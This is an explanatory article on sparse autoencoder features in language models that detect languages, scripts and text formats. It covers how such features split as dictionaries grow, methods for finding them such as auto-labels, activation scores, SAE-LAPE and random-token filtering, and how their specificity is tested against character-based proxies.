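# Language features in sparse autoencoders, and how they split as the dictionary grows

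## What a language feature is, and what it would mean for it to be real

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen from a long list. Each entry in the list, or dictionary, is a feature. Many features fire mainly on one recognisable kind of text, such as French, Arabic script, DNA sequences, or base64, which encodes files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. These are language features, where "language" loosely includes text formats.

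Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and that choice changes which features it contains. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs of several sizes on one small model (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). The dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. The model itself may have one base64 feature or dozens, or the question may have no answer until someone chooses a dictionary. The same problem arises for anyone who finds a "French feature".

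### Tokens, activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, single characters or sometimes parts of characters. Characters outside the Latin script often take several tokens, because the tokenizer (the program that splits the text) falls back on the bytes that computers use to store them. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the Arabic letter ث is two tokens, the bytes D8 and AB. Their main Arabic-script feature typically fires only on the last token of a split letter, and another feature in the same dictionary fires on the first byte. A feature that seems to detect a language may therefore detect only one position within that language's characters.

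The model computes vectors for every token, and the numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer adds to it the outputs of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which passes each token's vector through a row of simple units called neurons. An SAE can take its input from the residual stream or the MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues used the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small models, with 512 numbers per token in one and 1,024 in the other.

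At the end the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is almost zero if the model confidently predicted it, and ln 3, about 1.1, if the model spread its probability evenly over three candidates that included it. The loss can also measure how much removing a feature harms the model's predictions. If removing a feature raises the loss on French text and hardly anywhere else, that is evidence that the model relied on the feature for French.

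Single neurons, the simplest units to examine, tend to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists "is written in French" among its examples of a feature. It analyzes the smallest case of superposition, two features that share one number. Suppose French adds 1 to the number and Arabic subtracts 1. A readout that takes positive values as French and negative values as Arabic fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each is present independently with probability p, this readout recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's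 variance, which is about 0.99 when p is 0.01. A purely linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

Languages suit superposition because a passage is seldom in two languages at once. Bricken and colleagues offer this as the reason why the neuron closest to their Arabic-script feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. They describe a toy model with a single on-off neuron and four kinds of input, each followed by its own token. The cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron is reserved for one kind of input and ln 2 (about 0.69) if two kinds share it, so training favours the shared neuron. Because neurons can be mixed for either reason, they are a poor place to look for a French feature.

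### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

The encoder of an SAE takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each feature in the dictionary:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)_i

Here W_e is a learned matrix with one row per feature, b and b_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Most of the results are zero. A feature fires, or is active, on the tokens where its number is positive. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

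x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

The vector d_i is the decoder direction of feature i. It has length one, and the feature adds it to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. For a token in a French recipe, the sum might contain separate terms for French, the definite article and cooking.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a total of two costs small:

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ |f_i(x)|

In this formula, x̂ is the reconstruction. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, known as the L1 penalty, grows with the size of the activations, and α sets its weight relative to the error. Cunningham and colleagues hold the directions at a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making its directions longer and its activations smaller, with no gain in sparsity. The objective has no term for what a feature means or what the model later does with x. A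 label such as "French" and the claim that the model uses the feature are both hypotheses that someone adds afterwards.

The two settings that matter most here are dictionary size and sparsity. Dictionary size is the number of features the SAE can learn. Bricken and colleagues varied it from 512 to 131,072 (one to 256 times the number of neurons). Sparsity, written L0, is the average number of features active on one token. Both vary a good deal in current work. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, uses dictionaries of 16,384 features with an L0 between 10 and 20, whereas Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, work with hundreds of active features out of tens or hundreds of thousands.

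SAE designs differ in how they keep L0 low. The L1 penalty does it indirectly, by penalising the size of the activations. Smaller activations reduce the penalty even when the same features fire, so training biases all the activations downwards. TopK drops the penalty, keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets anything below it to zero, and penalises the number of active features directly. Qian and Scherrer use JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 and TopK SAEs for Qwen and Llama. Under TopK, a French feature can be set to zero on a French token because k other features had larger activations there, whereas under JumpReLU this depends only on the feature's own activation and threshold. Under either design, an inactive French feature doesn't prove that the model has stopped representing the language of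 the text.

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature, called the coarse feature, in a small dictionary. For example, three features replace the single base64 feature, and one of the three activates preferentially on digits. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionaries of growing size approach an idealised set of "true features", but later work has disputed this. Counting entries cannot settle the dispute because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the size of the dictionary is a setting of the SAE, while the number of features in the model is unknown, so a dictionary of 30 million entries would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

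### Three things that go by the name of a French feature

"French feature" can mean a feature that fires on French text, one that fires on the accented Latin characters common in French, or one that fires on mentions of France. Ordinary examples don't distinguish the three. All of them could fire on "Élodie habite à Besançon, en France", which is in French, has accents and names the country. "Le chat dort sur le lit" is in French but has no accents and doesn't mention France. "The café was closed" has only the accent, and "The train from Paris to Lyon was late" has only a reference to France.

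Features for languages and features for places both exist. Bricken and colleagues report a French feature in their dictionary of 512 features. In a larger dictionary for the same model, they found features for Australia and Canada, which raise the probability of Australian and Canadian place names where a place name would be grammatical. A feature that someone labelled "French" after reading a few news sentences could represent either the French language or France.

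The Arabic-script feature fires on Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic, so it represents a script rather than a language. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, which makes it easier to separate the effect of script from that of language. Karne measured how far the sets of active features overlap (as a share of all features active on either text) and found a mean of 0.73 when only the script changed and 0.50 when the script stayed Cyrillic and the language changed to Russian. This suggests that script affects which features are active less than language does. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for Hindi, where text in the original script and versions in Latin letters activate largely separate sets of language-associated units.

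The two results conflict less than they seem to. Karne counts every feature active on the last token of a sentence, including features for its content, while the Hindi comparison counts only units associated with particular languages. Karne also notes that models are rarely exposed to romanised text of that kind, whereas both Serbian alphabets are in everyday use. Changing the script may therefore leave most active features in place but replace the ones a researcher would call language features. Models do encode which script a sentence uses. In *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a linear classifier started near chance, but in later layers it could distinguish native-script from romanised versions of the same sentences almost perfectly.

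### Four senses in which a feature could be a real unit

Even when it is clear what a feature is supposed to detect, "real" can mean several things. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that claims about what a feature means, whether the model computes with it and whether it is useful need separate tests. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. For a language feature, the four main questions are whether it detects the language reliably, whether the model's output depends on it, whether it reappears under other conditions, and whether it resists being broken into simpler parts.

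Reliable detection requires both specificity, which is how often the text is French when the feature fires, and sensitivity, which is how often the feature fires when the text is French. A feature that fires only on the word "les" could have very high specificity but low sensitivity.

Testing whether the model's output depends on a feature requires an intervention. In directional ablation, researchers remove the component of the activations along the feature's direction and measure how much worse the model performs. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that ablating one language's features significantly reduces the model's ability only in that language. *LangFIR* (2026) likewise finds that removing a language's top two features in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B selectively raises the cross-entropy loss for that language.

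A feature recurs if a similar one appears when researchers change the dictionary size, the random seed (the starting numbers of the training run) or the model. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers that differed only in seed and matched each feature of one to the closest feature of the other. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.72. An atomic feature is one of the basic elements from which the model builds its activations, whatever the SAE's settings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) list atomicity, uniqueness and completeness as the three requirements for a canonical set of units, and they doubt that SAEs meet them.

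A feature can pass some of these tests and fail others. The easiest case to explain is when a feature detects a property but the model does not use the feature. The SAE learns only from activations, which contain a lot of information that later layers may ignore. Many properties of the input can be read even from a randomly initialised network, as Shi and colleagues note, so being able to read a property does not show that training led the network to use it.

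Qian and Scherrer found mismatches between the SAE features that distinguish languages and the interventions that change the output language. They copied the activations at the last token of a prompt from one translation task into another, one layer at a time. In the middle layers of a Gemma 3 model, a single direction was enough to switch the output towards English, but no set of SAE features reproduced the effect. In later layers, SAE features clearly distinguished related target languages, but interventions at the last token did not change the output language. However, the information that determines the output language in later layers may be at other token positions, which these interventions left alone, and the English signal may lie in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

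Interventions can also mislead. If two routes in the model carry the same information, ablating a feature on one of them may change little even though the model normally uses that feature. Conversely, an edit can change the model's answer through a route that was inactive before the edit, as in a case from Makelov and colleagues that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. Similarly, steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output, can make a model write French without showing how it does so on its own.

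A feature can also recur across models without being atomic. The base64 feature appeared so consistently that Bricken and colleagues used its presence to check whether a training run had worked, yet it splits when the dictionary grows. Its recurrence suggests that it is not an accident of one run, but it could still be a product of the method, because SAEs with the same objective and similar data may group the same things together each time. By contrast, Shi and colleagues report experiments in which individual features changed from seed to seed while the space they jointly spanned stayed much the same, so each run had found different axes for the same information. A French feature that fails to reappear may have been one such axis, and the model may represent French just as firmly without it.

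## Finding candidate language features in a dictionary

A dictionary can hold more than 100,000 features, and each layer of a model may have its own dictionary, so reading through them all to find a French feature is impractical. Researchers either search labels that a language model has written for the features, or run text in known languages through the model and rank the features by their activations. Candidates from either method still need testing, and the rankings depend heavily on which other languages are used for comparison.

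### Searching automatic labels

To label a feature, a program collects passages where the feature fires strongly and asks a language model what the active tokens have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website with an entry for each feature of many published SAEs, shows each label next to the output tokens that the feature promotes most. These tokens come from multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every next token. This calculation skips the layers between the feature and the output, so it captures only the feature's direct effect.

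Two labelling models can give the same feature different labels. Feature 9006 in a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has the label "French words or phrases" from GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o mini described it as firing on the abbreviation "FR" and its variants. The tokens it promotes fit the second description better, since they include ONT, ANCE, ANK, ESH, AMES and ACTION, which after "FR" complete FRONT, FRANCE, FRANK, FRESH, FRAMES and FRACTION. Feature 4238 in the same dictionary looks much more like a French feature, since both of its labels on Neuronpedia mention French and it promotes "qui", "au", "du" and "dé". Anyone who searched the GPT-3.5 Turbo labels for "French" would have found both features, and the wording would not have shown that one of the labels was probably wrong.

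The entries also give each feature's density, the share of sampled tokens on which it fires. Feature 9006 has a density of 0.022%, and feature 4238 has a density of 0.166%. The sample comes from OpenWebText, which is mostly English web pages, so a feature can have a low density even if it fires on most French tokens. If one token in a thousand were French, a feature that fired on every French token and nothing else would have a density of 0.1%.

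Labels are also inconclusive when a dictionary has two plausible French features. Features 43857 and 90407 both belong to a dictionary for layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Neuronpedia labels one as detecting pieces of French words, especially those with accented letters, and the other as detecting French-language words. Their densities are almost equal, at 0.047% and 0.045%. Their promoted tokens don't help, since they include fragments of computer code and English words such as "ammunition" and "vaping". This is unsurprising in layer 11 of a 32-layer model, where a feature can act mainly through later layers. The two features might fire on the same tokens, or they might divide French between them. Comparing their activations on the same French passages would show which. If one of them depends on accents, it should respond weakly to "Le chat dort sur le lit", which has none.

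*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such labels predict a feature's behaviour. The study covered 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. GPT-4.1 wrote a label for each feature from its 40 strongest examples. A language model then predicted, from the label alone, whether the feature would fire on each of 100 other examples, half of which activated it. The median accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For the French features, 94% of the predictions that a feature would fire on a sentence were right, but the predictions missed about a third of the sentences on which the features did fire.

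Labels tend to be too narrow because they describe only the strongest examples. One feature in layer 10 has a label about King Sejong, the Joseon dynasty and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but it fires somewhere in nearly every Korean passage that Andrylie and colleagues collected. A model that relied on the label recognised only 4% of the examples that activated the feature, and a label search for "Korean language" could easily have missed it. Labels remain popular because they are cheap. Writing all 540 cost about $5, while checking them cost about $45.

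### Comparing mean activations across languages

Ranking features by their response to text in known languages avoids the need for the labels. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* does this with parallel text, using a test set of the same sentences in ten languages (English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Arabic). Because the content is the same, a feature for cooking or football should respond about equally to all ten versions, and a large difference between them should come from the language.

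The score of a feature for French is its mean activation on French tokens, minus the average of its mean activations on the other languages:

score(French) = μ(French) − average of μ(L) over the other languages L

A hypothetical feature has a mean activation of 8.0 on French, 1.2 on Spanish, 0.1 on English and 0 on Japanese. The average of the other three languages is 0.43, so its score for French is 8.0 − 0.43 = 7.57. If its mean on Spanish were 7.0 instead, that average would rise to 2.37, but the feature would still score 5.63 for French, and it would score 4.30 for Spanish. A feature for Romance languages in general can therefore rank near the top of both the French and Spanish lists.

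Adding more comparison languages makes this worse if most of them are unrelated to French. When the score averages over nine other languages instead of three, raising the Spanish mean from 1.2 to 7.0 would lower the French score by only 0.64. A stricter score would subtract the highest of the other means instead of their average. In the four-language example, the same increase would lower this stricter score from 6.8 to 1.0.

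*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* reports a real case like the invented one. In layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the feature with the second-highest French score is also one of the top two for Spanish. The highest-scoring feature is usually a safer choice. For most languages it scores well above the rest, although some languages have a strong runner-up. But a high score gives no information about languages outside the comparison. Italian is not among the ten languages compared, so responding equally to French and Italian would not lower a feature's French score.

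The score is also a difference in raw activation, so features with large activations tend to score higher. A feature with a mean of 20 on French and 11 on every other language would score 9.0 and outrank the French feature in the example, even though it is highly active on every language. The mean also combines how often a feature fires with how strongly it fires. A mean of 1 on French could come from an activation of 1 on every token or an activation of 20 on one token in twenty, which would be very different features. Checking the mean for each language reveals the first problem, and checking the share of tokens on which the feature fires reveals the second.

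### Counting how often a feature fires

SAE-LAPE, the method that Andrylie and colleagues introduced, ignores the strength of activations and counts how often they occur. They adapted it from a test for language-specific neurons, and the name stands for language activation probability entropy. For each feature and each language k, the method estimates p_k, the probability that the feature fires on a token of that language. It divides these probabilities by their sum to get shares q_k that add up to one, and then computes their entropy:

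H = −Σ q_k ln q_k

Entropy is zero if the feature fires in only one language and highest if it fires equally often in all of them. For example, a hypothetical feature that fires on 40% of French tokens, 6% of Spanish tokens and 2% each of English and Japanese tokens has shares of 0.80, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.04. Its entropy is 0.69, against a maximum of ln 4, or 1.39. If it fired on 35% of Spanish tokens instead of 6%, the entropy would rise only to 0.89. A feature with low entropy may therefore fire mainly in two related languages rather than one.

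The method adds filters to deal with this. A feature must fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples of some language. The method then assigns the feature to every language where its firing probability is at least half of its highest, and keeps only features assigned to a single language. The invented feature that fires on 40% of French and 35% of Spanish tokens would be removed because it would be assigned to both languages. If it fired on only 19% of Spanish tokens, it would be kept as a French feature.

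Andrylie and colleagues applied SAE-LAPE to all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, with 131,072 features per layer and text in 15 languages. The method classified 540 of about two million features as specific to one language, some of them only loosely. For example, an English feature in the last layer that responds to the structure of formal writing has an entropy of 1.90, about the same as a feature that fires equally often in six or seven languages. It passes because it fires less than half as often in any other language as in English, although those lower rates together raise its entropy.

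Because the method ignores how strongly a feature fires, it can also select features that fire most strongly on something other than the language they are selected for. One feature in layer 8 passes as Japanese but fires most strongly on parts of Bulgarian words, and a Turkish feature in layer 10 fires most strongly on verb endings in Romance languages. A French feature in layer 5 fires often enough on French text to pass as a language feature, but the tokens it promotes include "France", "Quebec" and the Korean and Chinese names for France, which suggests a feature for the country.

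The filters favour context features, which fire on most tokens of one kind of text. They tend to reject token-in-context features, which fire on certain tokens only within one kind of text, such as on "les" in French text. For example, a feature that fires on 3% of French tokens and nowhere else has an entropy of zero, but SAE-LAPE would not report it because it fails the 10% threshold.

To check the whole set of features, Andrylie and colleagues used them to identify the language of passages from WiLI-2018, a language identification benchmark. Their classifier runs a passage through the model, counts how often each language's features fire across all layers, and chooses the language with the highest count. On Llama 3.2 1B it scored slightly below fastText, a standard text classifier that doesn't use the language model, while a similar classifier built from language-specific neurons did poorly.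 On Gemma 2 2B the SAE classifier was 92.4% accurate, compared with 98.3% for fastText, and on Gemma 2 9B it was 91.7% accurate.

These averages don't show how badly the classifier did on English. On Gemma 2 2B it recognised only 9.8% of the English passages, and its F1 score for English (which combines precision and recall) was 0.177. On the 9B model it recognised none, so its F1 score was 0. It recognised every Turkish passage on that model, but only 47.3% of the passages it labelled Turkish were Turkish. For the totals to add up, it must have labelled more than four fifths of the English passages as Turkish. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that counting favours languages with many features, and English has the fewest of the 15 languages in both Gemma models.

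In the test on Llama, the count led the classifier to label a German sentence as Russian. The sentence is about the Russian chess player Olga Girja and gives her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. One of the Russian features, in layer 10, fires on her name in both scripts, and the tokens it promotes include "Sergey", "Moscow" and "Dmitry". The classifier also had 26 features for Russian and 13 for German, which may have contributed to the error. High accuracy on ordinary passages therefore shows that the features identify languages well as a group, though an individual feature may respond to Russian names.

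### Removing features that also fire on random tokens

Both rankings need text in several languages. *LangFIR* describes a search that needs only text in the target language and random tokens. For French, the search would start with about 100 French sentences. For each one, it generates a sequence of about the same length by drawing tokens at random from the model's vocabulary. It runs both sets through the model and the SAE and records which features fire at least once in each sequence. It then takes the features that fire in every French sentence and removes those that also fire in every random sequence.

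Many features that always fire on French text have nothing to do with French. They respond to punctuation, spaces or other general properties of text, and random tokens trigger them too. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost all the features that always fired on a language's text also fired on random tokens, and removing these usually left fewer than five features per language. The result stopped changing much by about 100 sentences. It was also stable when features had to fire in only 80% of the sequences instead of all of them, although requiring all of them can exclude weaker language features.

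The 540 features from SAE-LAPE are spread over 15 languages and 16 layers, an average of 2.25 for each language in each layer. This is consistent with the other search's count of fewer than five, which is for one language in one layer. The 11 French features in Llama 3.2 1B average less than one per layer. Both searches therefore suggest that few features in any layer respond broadly to one language, although they used different models, and one took activations from the residual stream while the other took them from the MLP outputs.

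The rules also admit different features. Random-token filtering requires only one activation per sentence, so a feature that fires on one token in every French sentence passes. If the sentences have 30 tokens, that feature fires on about 3% of tokens and fails SAE-LAPE's threshold. Random-token filtering can therefore return a feature for a very common French word, or for one position in the sentence, as a French feature.

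The method does not rule out features shared by closely related languages. A feature that fires on both French and Spanish would appear in every French sentence and would probably be absent from at least some random sequences, so the subtraction would leave it in place. *LangFIR* compares the top features for English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, and finds that each responds strongly to its own language and hardly at all to the others. Portuguese is the only Romance language among them, so the comparison could not reveal a feature that Portuguese shares with Spanish or French. A search that starts with French text alone should therefore end with a check on Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and, if possible, Catalan. This check requires text in other languages, but the sentences need not be translations of each other, and only a handful of features remain to be examined.

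### How the SAE's training data limits the search

All these methods can find only what the SAE has learned from its training text. The Llama 3.2 1B SAEs in the SAE-LAPE study come from EleutherAI, a research group that trained them on a sample of web documents in five languages. English made up 74% of the documents. One might expect the languages in the sample to have the most features, but Andrylie and colleagues found the opposite. All five have fewer language-specific features than any of the other ten languages, as these examples show:

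| Language | Share of the SAE's training documents | Features that passed SAE-LAPE, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| German | 8.3% | 13 |
| Spanish | 7.2% | 5 |
| French | 6.8% | 11 |
| Italian | 3.7% | 18 |
| Russian | not among the five languages | 26 |
| Japanese | not among the five languages | 33 |
| Vietnamese | not among the five languages | 37 |

SAE-LAPE counts only features that fire on more than 10% of a language's tokens, so the table doesn't show that the SAE represents Vietnamese in more detail than French. An SAE trained on a lot of French can learn many narrow features for French words and constructions, and none of them may fire often enough to count. The TopK design of these SAEs probably adds to the effect, because it keeps up to 32 features active on every token, whatever its language. If a dictionary has few features that suit Vietnamese, the same ones must fire repeatedly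 on Vietnamese text, and they easily pass the threshold. On French text, more features can share the 32 places, so each can fire less often.

The promoted tokens fit this explanation. Several of the French features promote recognisable French words, such as "encore", "aussi" and "toujours". Many of the Vietnamese features promote fragments with no obvious connection to Vietnamese, and one in layer 5 promotes "Romanian" and "Romania". These may be general-purpose features that the SAE uses on Vietnamese because it lacks better ones. But promoted tokens are weak evidence in the earlier layers, and nobody has tested this explanation by training the same SAEs on a different mixture of languages and counting the features again. The number of features per language also depends on dictionary size, so counts from dictionaries of different sizes are not directly comparable.

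*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares SAEs trained only on English with SAEs trained on several languages, though for another purpose. It does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Both kinds of SAE had the same architecture and settings and were trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. The paper argues that most features in an SAE trained only on English represent patterns common in English, so features for other languages are weak or missing. A direction that appears to represent French might then consist largely of features learned from English.

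The evidence for this comes from steering the model's output language. On Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual SAEs gave better results than the English-only ones on every reported measure, including how often the output was in the intended language. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were smaller. Better steering is consistent with better language features, but it is an indirect measure. Each steering vector combines many features, so we can infer little about any one of them from its success. Still, the comparison is a good reason to check an SAE's training data before concluding that a language has no feature. Gemma Scope, the widely used set of SAEs for Gemma 2, was trained mainly on English text, so if a search there finds no clean Turkish feature, the cause could be the dictionary rather than the model.

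### Why English yields few features

English is the language with the most training data in these models, yet all three ranking methods have trouble with it. The mean-difference study found that English behaves differently and excluded it from later experiments. SAE-LAPE found so few English features in Gemma 2 that its classifier almost never recognised English. *LangFIR* consistently found fewer features for English than for other languages. The top English feature had a mean activation close to zero, whereas the top feature in every other language was clearly dominant. Removing the English features barely changed the model's loss on English text.

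The studies offer two explanations. *LangFIR* suggests that models trained mostly on English entangle general concepts with English. A feature for "large" or "yesterday" might then partly encode that the text is English, with no separate feature for the language. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English features are more fine-grained because English dominates the training data of both the model and the SAE. They found one feature in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B for conversational English and another for formal or factual writing. If the SAE splits English further in this way, most of the resulting features will fire too rarely to pass a frequency threshold.

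The SAE's formula allows a simpler explanation, because it adds an offset b to every reconstruction. If nearly all the training text is English, b can capture whatever English tokens have in common without reducing sparsity. The SAE would then need a feature for French text but none for English, so the model could represent English clearly even if the dictionary had no entry for it.

The search methods may also cause part of the shortage. A random sequence drawn from Llama's vocabulary contains many English words and word pieces, so a feature for English words could fire at least once in every such sequence. Random-token filtering would then discard it as a general feature. A Polish feature is much less likely to fire in every sequence. This can't explain why SAE-LAPE, which uses no random tokens, also struggles with English.

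Training the SAE on a more even mixture of languages would help to separate these explanations. If the offset or the fine-grained features are the cause, a broad English feature should become more likely as the share of English in the SAE's training data falls. If the model itself mixes English with general concepts, changing the SAE's data should make less difference. The matched SAEs in *Multilingual Steering by Design* would suit this test, but in the paper's translation experiments, English is always the source and steering is only towards the 20 other languages.

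## Testing what the feature responds to: language, script or single tokens

A feature that ranks first for French might respond to the language, to accented letters or to a few very common words. To find out which, researchers compare its activations with an independent classification of the text. A simple program can classify some kinds of text, because their characters are nearly enough to identify them. The first detailed tests therefore used Arabic and Hebrew script, DNA and base64. Later experiments tested languages that share an alphabet.

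### Scoring text by its characters

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored every token for how well it fits each of these four kinds of text, and compared the scores with the activations of the matching feature. The score of a string s is

log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

where the context is the kind of text, such as DNA. P(s | context) is the probability of the string in text of that kind, and P(s) is its probability in the training data as a whole. A positive score means that the string is more probable in that context than in general. Bricken and colleagues chose this ratio because a feature's activation adds in proportion to the model's scores for the next token, which are on a logarithmic scale, so they expected activations to track log-likelihoods. They call their scores proxies.

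Both probabilities come from very simple models. P(s) is the product of the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string. For DNA, each of the letters A, T, C and G has probability 1/4. For base64, each of the 64 permitted characters has probability 1/64, and any other character has probability 10⁻¹⁰.

Suppose the tokens AGT and GCC each make up one in 100,000 tokens of the data. The string AGTGCC then has a probability of (1/4)⁶, or 1/4,096, as DNA and 10⁻¹⁰ in general, so its DNA score is about 14.7 (using natural logarithms). The word "the" contains only characters that base64 permits, but it is so common elsewhere that its base64 score is negative. If it made up 1% of all tokens, the score would be about −7.9.

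Scripts are easier, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, puts Arabic letters in their own blocks. By Bayes' rule, the ratio simplifies to P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). The numerator is 1 if every character in the string comes from an Arabic block and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. If P(Arabic) is 0.0013, the score, which is the natural log of the ratio, is about 6.6 or −16.4, so it is effectively binary. For a token that is only part of a letter, the numerator is the share of the token's occurrences that belong to Arabic script.

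Each token receives the highest score of any string that ends with it, because a feature may respond to a long run of text, not just the current token. For DNA, only strings of at least two tokens count, since a single token such as CAT also occurs in ordinary writing. A space never counts as Arabic, even between two Arabic words, because every string that ends with a space contains a character outside the Arabic Unicode blocks.

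### Specificity at weak and strong activations

Tokens in Arabic script make up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the main Arabic feature fires, about 620 times the base rate. The share rises with activation strength, from 25% where the feature barely fires (still about 190 times the base rate) to 98% where the activation is above 5. Looking only at the strongest examples would therefore overestimate the feature's specificity.

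Weak activations matter less to the model's output. In a one-layer transformer, a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is roughly proportional to its activation, and most of the Arabic feature's total activation falls on Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues suggest one general reason why features can behave inconsistently at low activations: the SAE may have learned a direction at a slight angle to the ideal one, so the feature also responds slightly to something else. The matching feature in the transformer they trained from a second random seed is more specific at low activations, so some of the stray firing may be an accident of one training run.

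Specificity also depends on how common the language is in the test data. Suppose a French feature fires on 90% of French tokens and 1% of all others. If half the test text is French, about 99% of the tokens it fires on are French. If only 1% of the text is French, as might be the case in a mostly English collection, that figure drops to about 48%. A balanced test set can therefore make a mediocre detector look excellent, so researchers should measure specificity on a realistic mixture of text, or at least correct for the base rate.

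The proxy also counts the feature's firing on Farsi and Urdu as correct, so even a specificity of 98% can't show that the feature detects the Arabic language. To measure its specificity for Arabic, one would have to separate Arabic passages from Farsi and Urdu ones, and the characters alone are often not enough to tell them apart.

### What the features miss and what the proxies get wrong

Specificity doesn't count the tokens that a feature should fire on but doesn't. To account for both these misses and false activations, Bricken and colleagues computed the correlation between each feature's activation and its proxy. If the text is rare and the feature is either on or off, this correlation is close to the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity. For example, a specificity of 0.81 and a sensitivity of 0.68 would give a correlation of about 0.74.

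Real activations vary in size, which lowers the correlation further. Suppose a feature fired on every Arabic token and nothing else, and the standard deviation of its activations on those tokens was half their mean. Its correlation with a yes-or-no proxy would still be only about 0.89. The correlations below therefore can't be read as accuracy scores.

| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Likely reasons for the shortfall |
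|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy rejects DNA that contains spaces, punctuation or missing bases, and the feature can miss the first few tokens of a sequence |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover the prefix "al-" and the first bytes of split letters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature covers the first byte of most Hebrew letters, and the proxy rejects spaces and punctuation |
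| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy accepts hexadecimal strings, and another feature covers single digits |

Other features fire on the Arabic script that the main Arabic feature misses. In a random sample of text, the main feature failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix ال ("al-"), the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. When a narrower feature fires exactly where a broader one doesn't, the cause may be feature absorption, which a later section explains. The main feature also misses the first byte of split letters, which, as noted earlier, a different feature covers. Measuring the main feature alone would therefore understate how well the dictionary represents Arabic script.

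Byte tokens probably matter more for Hebrew. Most letters in the basic Hebrew block begin with the byte D7, and a separate feature fires on that byte and predicts the one that completes the letter. If every letter took two tokens and the main feature fired only on the second, its sensitivity would be 50%, and its correlation could not exceed about 0.71 even if it never fired outside Hebrew. The observed correlation is lower still, partly because the proxy counts the feature's strong activations on spaces and punctuation as errors, although they apparently occur within Hebrew text. The feature also fires weakly on other non-Latin scripts.

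For DNA, the proxy is wrong more often than the feature. Bricken and colleagues took random examples at several activation levels and examined those where the two disagreed. In all but two of these, the feature fired on DNA that the proxy had rejected. The proxy rejected one sequence containing the triplets "TGG AGT" because of the space between them. The feature also fired on the characters '- in "5'-TCT", which introduce a DNA sequence without being part of one. Firing there is useful because the model has to predict the sequence that follows, and turning the feature off made those predictions worse. The feature's one real error is starting late, as in one example where it missed a token of DNA and began firing on the next.

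The base64 proxy has the opposite fault, since it accepts too much. Hexadecimal, another way of encoding data as text, uses only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, all of which base64 permits. Hexadecimal strings are also unlike ordinary writing, so P(s) is low and the score comes out positive. The dictionary has a separate feature for hexadecimal, and the base64 feature correctly does not respond to those strings. Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the low correlation to the proxy's breadth. The base64 feature does miss single digits, a gap covered later in the discussion of how it splits.

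A correlation of 0.38 would therefore have been a poor reason to reject the base64 feature. A low correlation can result from a bad feature or a bad proxy, and you can usually tell which by reading a few dozen examples where the feature and the proxy disagree.

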